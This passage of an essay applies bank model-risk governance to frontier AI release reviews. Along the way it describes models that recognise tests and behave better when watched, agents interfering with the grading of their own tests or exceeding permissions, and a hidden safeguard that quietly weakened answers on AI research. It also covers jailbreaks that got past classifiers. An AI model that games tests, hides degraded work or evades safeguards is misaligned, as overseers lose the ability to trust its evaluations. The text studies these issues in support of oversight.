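An inventory is the easiest practice to copy, but an AI company would have to fill it in differently. A bank's credit model estimates one quantity for one purpose, so a validator can check how well it does that. The same frontier model may draft a letter, repair a company's software and look for weaknesses in a power grid's computers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that this range of uses causes problems from the first step, when a developer has to state what a system is for. They want developers to consider foreseeable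 misuse as well, but report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

A company can avoid much of this by listing uses instead of models and ranking each use by what the model could do there. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) suggests ranking AI agents by how independently they act, whether anyone can reverse their actions, and how much they can reach. Nagaraj and Lee work in the Federal Reserve system but write in a personal capacity. They think inventories, design reviews and the three lines carry over from banks to AI agents, effective challenge and monitoring carry over in part, and capital does not.

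Independence matters because risk accumulates with every step an agent takes before anyone looks at its work. If the chance of a harmful action is h at each step, then over T steps

P(at least one harmful action) = 1 − (1 − h)^T.

If h, the chance of harm at each step, is 1 in 10,000, an agent that takes 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of doing something harmful, and one that takes 1,000 steps has a 9.5% chance. The same model should therefore have separate entries as a chat assistant and as an agent that works overnight. Nobody knows h precisely, and Nagaraj and Lee warn that attackers work to make any past estimate obsolete, but a rough figure is enough for ranking.

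### Reviewers who own shares and face a release date

The Federal Reserve defines effective challenge as requiring expertise, independence and standing. An AI company can hire people with the expertise, but their independence is harder to ensure if the company pays them partly in shares.

Suppose a reviewer owns $2 million of a frontier AI company's shares, and investors would mark the shares down by 5% if a new model came out late. Refusing to approve the model would cost the reviewer $100,000. A bank can take its validators out of the lending division's bonus pool, but an AI company's share price reflects the whole company, so moving reviewers out of one division's pool wouldn't remove the conflict. The company would have to pay its reviewers in cash and have them sell any shares they already own. Replacing $500,000 in shares with cash for each of 50 reviewers would cost $25 million a year,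 which is little for a company that spends billions on computing.

Shares also give reviewers a reason to prevent a disaster, but not a strong enough one. A shareholder can lose no more than the value of the shares, while a disaster could do far more damage than that to people who own none.

A release date puts pressure on reviewers whatever their financial stake. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it changed five published test results the same day. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that the model's reported hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, dropped from 4.2% to 2% within about three hours. The figure for the previous model dropped from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance users would get.

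That may well be true, and the older model benefited too. But the new model's hallucination rate went from about a third of its predecessor's to about a fifth, and a reviewer would have had one afternoon to find out why. Banks freeze the evidence before they approve a model. AI companies could do the same, and postpone the release if a result changes after the cut-off.

An AI company could give its reviewers more authority than JPMorgan's validators had by making its servers reject any model the reviewers haven't signed. Executives may object that a rival will release something worse while they wait. If the company finds this argument convincing, it can openly set a looser standard, but the argument doesn't justify letting the people who want the release decide whether the model meets the standard.

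### Testing for harms that haven't happened

Outcomes analysis is the hardest practice to transfer. A VaR model produces about 250 results a year to check, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to compare with a developer's estimates.

Other industries have estimated the risk of accidents that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 1975 study of nuclear reactors split a rare accident into smaller failures with known probabilities. If a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and its backup independently does the same, both fail about once in 10,000 times. The method assumes that engineers can list the ways a plant might fail. Jackson and colleagues think the method fits large language models poorly, because they work in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. The EU's code of practice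 calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but experts don't agree on what that is.

Reviewers can test a frontier model directly, but a clean result doesn't rule out rare failures. Suppose a model sabotages its user's work once in 10,000 tasks. Reviewers who run 1,000 tests have a 90% chance of seeing no sabotage, yet if customers give the model ten million tasks a day, it will sabotage about 1,000 of them. Running about 30,000 tests would give reviewers a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. That is practical for many kinds of task, which gives AI reviewers an advantage over banks, since a bank can't recruit 30,000 new borrowers for a test and wait to see which ones default.

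This calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A scorecard does, but a frontier model can sometimes tell when it is being tested. If the model in the example recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those, its rate of sabotage in tests drops to 1 in 100,000, and 30,000 tests have a 74% chance of finding nothing. An update to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. AI agents have also interfered with the grading of their own tests.

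Reviewers can keep the model from accessing the grading and build tests from real work. They can also apply outcomes analysis to frequent, minor incidents. Before a release, developers might predict that an agent will exceed its permissions in 2 of every 100,000 tasks. If monitoring finds 30 per 100,000, they understand the model less well than they thought, even if none of those incidents caused damage. An accurate forecast of minor incidents would be weaker evidence about severe ones, since a model that intended serious harm might deliberately avoid minor violations.

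### Safeguards as overlays

A bank that knows its model is wrong about hotels can leave the model alone and adjust the output. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. Two months earlier, it had restricted a model of the same class to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. For the public version, Anthropic added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about subjects such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. The classifiers sent those requests to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had made the classifiers broad so that it could release the model quickly, and they also caught many harmless requests.

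Adding the safeguard, like adding an overlay, was quicker than rebuilding the model. But a small error in an overlay does little damage because the overlay corrects a total, whereas people can keep trying to get past a safeguard. If it stops 99% of independent attempts, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic aims to make successful attacks so slow and difficult that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a short initial test.

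Banks tend to keep overlays too long because that is easier than fixing the model. An AI company instead has an incentive to remove a safeguard too early, because blocking harmless requests annoys customers.

On 7 August Anthropic replaced the biology classifier with a narrower one, which cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company asked internal and outside experts for feedback, rewrote the rules that define a dangerous request, and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. Anthropic gave no figure for the harmful requests that get through, and no sign that any outside expert could have refused the change.

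Anthropic may have been right to narrow its biology safeguard, since the old classifier had blocked people who wanted help with their lab results. But the company itself decided when its safeguard was too strict. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to record how it will decide when to reduce or remove an adjustment, and an AI company could do this before launch. For example, it might promise to narrow the biology safeguard only when a new version stops at least 990 of 1,000 harmful requests that outside experts wrote and the safeguard's developers have never seen. Someone outside the product team would then confirm the result. Publishing the threshold wouldn't help attackers much as long as the requests stayed secret.

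The PRA also expects banks to show results with and without an adjustment. Fable 5 initially had one hidden safeguard, which made its answers less effective when it detected requests about developing frontier language models. Willison recounts in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and agreed to make the safeguard visible. Hidden safeguards are a particular problem for outside testers, who can't tell whether a poor answer reflects the model's ability or the company's policy.

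When a bank needs the same overlay year after year, the PRA expects it to consider rebuilding the model. That advice is harder to apply to frontier AI. Anthropic kept the same kind of safeguards on Fable 5.1, and removing the knowledge that helps attackers would also make the model less useful to people who defend computers or develop medicines. If the safeguards stay, reviewers need to keep testing them with new attacks.

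### Reviews triggered by change

Between 9 June and 7 August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier, its biology classifier and the model that takes over blocked requests. A yearly review would have missed nearly all of these changes. Aldridge and Krawciw's objection to periodic review of retrained financial models applies even more strongly here.

AI companies could instead review a model when it changes. A full review of every change would delay releases too much, so the depth of the review has to match the significance of the change. A new training run, new tools or wider permissions might call for a full review, while a small adjustment might need only an automatic rerun of a fixed set of tests.

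Small adjustments add up, however. If each of ten updates lets through another 0.2% of harmful requests, no single update looks alarming, but together they let through another 2%. Reviewers should therefore compare each version with both the previous version and the last one that had a full review.

### AI systems as reviewers

More frequent reviews need more staff, and AI companies will be tempted to use their own models as reviewers. Evidence so far suggests this could work for some parts of a review.

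*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored the proposals again. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were well apart, then asked models which proposal in each pair the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher.

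The best score, 60% of 92 pairs, is about 55 correct. Guessing would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5, so this was barely distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 did better, with 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. The human figure of 83% agreement is also uncertain, because it comes from only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

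A second experiment supports much the same conclusion. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments. Their top choices matched the most valuable experiment more often than random picks would have, but Kanke could not show that they did better than taking the first experiment the model wrote down. AI models also judged which experiments were valuable, so the study partly measured whether AI systems agree with one another.

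AI systems do much better when they can measure their progress. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave AI systems the task of reducing ten known problems, including deception and flattery, that public tests can score. The systems' best methods significantly reduced all ten.

Choosing between research proposals and approving a release are different tasks, but both require judgement about questions with no known right answer. A sensible company would have AI systems rerun tests, search logs and compare versions, and leave people to decide whether the tests cover the real dangers. It should also avoid having a model review closely related models. Nagaraj and Lee point out that a fault in a shared model reaches every agent built on it at once, and an AI reviewer with the same fault might miss it.

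Before relying on an AI reviewer, the company can measure its competence, for example by planting 20 serious errors in 200 old test reports and counting how many the reviewer finds. Banks could usefully test human validators the same way.

### Auditors and open problems

Schuett argues for internal audit by citing research from other industries that links it to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are correlations, and well-run companies may simply be more willing to hire auditors.

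Ziosi and colleagues are more wary of existing frameworks. They note that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrow systems. They also find that the safety practices now emerging often fit poorly with established risk management, and may even undermine it. They sort these difficulties into three kinds, without proposing solutions: problems that experts don't know how to solve, practices that conflict with existing frameworks, and accepted practices that organisations carry out poorly.

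This distinction helps reconcile the two positions. Experts don't know how to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and auditors won't solve that problem. But Schuett's argument holds for internal audit, because an auditor doesn't need such an estimate to discover that a reviewer approved a model before the test results existed.

### Safety buffers in place of capital

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses before depositors lose anything. If a credit model understates losses by $40 million, the bank can cover them with its capital and stay in business.

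Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents can have no equivalent of bank capital. Capital works because a dollar can cover a dollar of any loss, and because money is replaceable. There is no agreed way to weigh a leaked medical record against a failed power station, and the leak can't be undone. They conclude that only prevention helps against irreversible harm. Their proof assumes that reviewers can't intercept an action in time, so it doesn't rule out requiring someone to approve the action first.

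Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, thinks AI companies can nevertheless borrow from the capital rules. Under this proposal, which covers the AI systems that companies use internally, a riskier system triggers stricter precautions, much as riskier loans require more capital. Mehta measures the potential damage from a model m as

ECAR(m) = C(m) × A(m) × R(m),

where C is the computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. Autonomy and reach run from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems.

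A second measure counts hours of expert testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access. In Mehta's illustration, testers who can only send the model questions get an access weight of 0.2, and those who can examine its internals get 1. If the testers are equally independent, 400 hours of question-only testing count for less (80) than 100 hours of testing with access to the internals. A third measure scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. Poor results lead to precautions such as network isolation, slower deployment and independent audits.

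A company could lower its score by understating the inputs. If it put a model's reach at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the measured damage would fall by two thirds. German banks' risk estimates give good reason to expect companies to do this. Mehta's remedies include standard tables for assigning the scores, publication of both the company's figure and the standard one, and outside audits. They resemble the Basel rule that a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure.

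Mehta acknowledges that the analogy has limits. A company's AI capabilities don't appear on an auditable balance sheet, no market continuously reprices its risk, and no central bank can step in if the precautions fail. Ratios and tiers might therefore give false assurance. But these buffers should be judged more like a bank's materiality ranking than like its capital, because they don't absorb losses. A ranking can be useful even when its inputs are rough.

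### A government with the power to stop

Outside reviewers at AI companies have no legal powers, but a government can stop a model, as one did three days after Anthropic released Fable 5.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not immediately check nationality reliably, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the new safeguards, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

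Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. If it is right, the government took a product away from every customer because of a technique that gave attackers almost nothing new.

The order shows that outside power works, since Anthropic had a stronger safeguard within weeks. But by Anthropic's account, governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies action. Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and has promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. Both steps are voluntary. A bank examiner who finds a weakness can issue a finding, request a plan and escalate if the bank does nothing. A law that let AI supervisors impose smaller remedies first, such as a deadline or a limit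 on one use, would come closer to bank examination.

### A release review from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 March. On 11 January it adds two entries to its inventory, one for a chat assistant and one for a coding agent that can work alone for 1,000 steps. The second entry lists the head of product as the agent's owner and records that the agent can use the internet and change customers' software. An earlier version came close to the company's threshold for hacking ability, so the company gives the agent a full review.

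The head of review can refuse the release. This person reports to the board's safety committee, owns no shares in the company and can lose the job only by a vote of that committee. The company's servers won't run a model for customers without the head of review's digital signature. The developers must freeze the model and its test results on 10 February. By 20 February the reviewers have three findings:

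| Finding | Evidence | What would close it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The safeguard misses too many requests for help with cyberattacks | It stops 962 of 1,000 requests written by outsiders | It stops at least 990 of 1,000 new ones |
| The model may behave better in tests than in use | It mentions being tested in 14% of test tasks and 1% of ordinary work | It mentions this in under 2% of tests built from ordinary work, and still behaves well |
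| Engineers can change the safeguard without approval | Access records show three such changes in January | Software blocks any change without a second person's approval |

The head of product wants to go ahead anyway, because a rival is about to launch and each week of delay will cost $10 million in sales. The head of review approves the chat assistant on condition that requests about hacking go to an older model, but refuses to release the agent as planned. Only 200 vetted customers may use it, for up to 50 steps at a time, and a person must check the work before the next run starts or any change takes effect.

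This permission expires on 31 May. If nobody signs a new one, the servers stop running the agent on 1 June. The chief executive can appeal a refusal to sign to the safety committee, which may overrule it if its members put their names and reasons in writing, but in this case the chief executive appeals and loses.

The engineers fix the approval system in March, and a reviewer closes the finding after trying and failing to make an unapproved change. In May a new safeguard stops 993 of 1,000 requests. The outside experts wrote new requests for this test in case the developers had trained the safeguard on the old ones. But the model still mentions being tested in 9% of the new test tasks. The head of review gives another 5,000 customers access and keeps the 50-step limit and the human checks until 31 August.

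If the chance of a harmful action is 1 in 10,000 at each step, the limit reduces the risk in each run from 9.5% to 0.5%. A customer could raise the risk back to 9.5% by chaining 20 short runs, so the limit helps only if the person checking between runs does so carefully. By the end of May, the company may have lost as much as $130 million in sales. It can calculate that loss fairly well, but it will probably never know whether the restrictions prevented an attack, so the head of review will have to defend the next refusal without that evidence.
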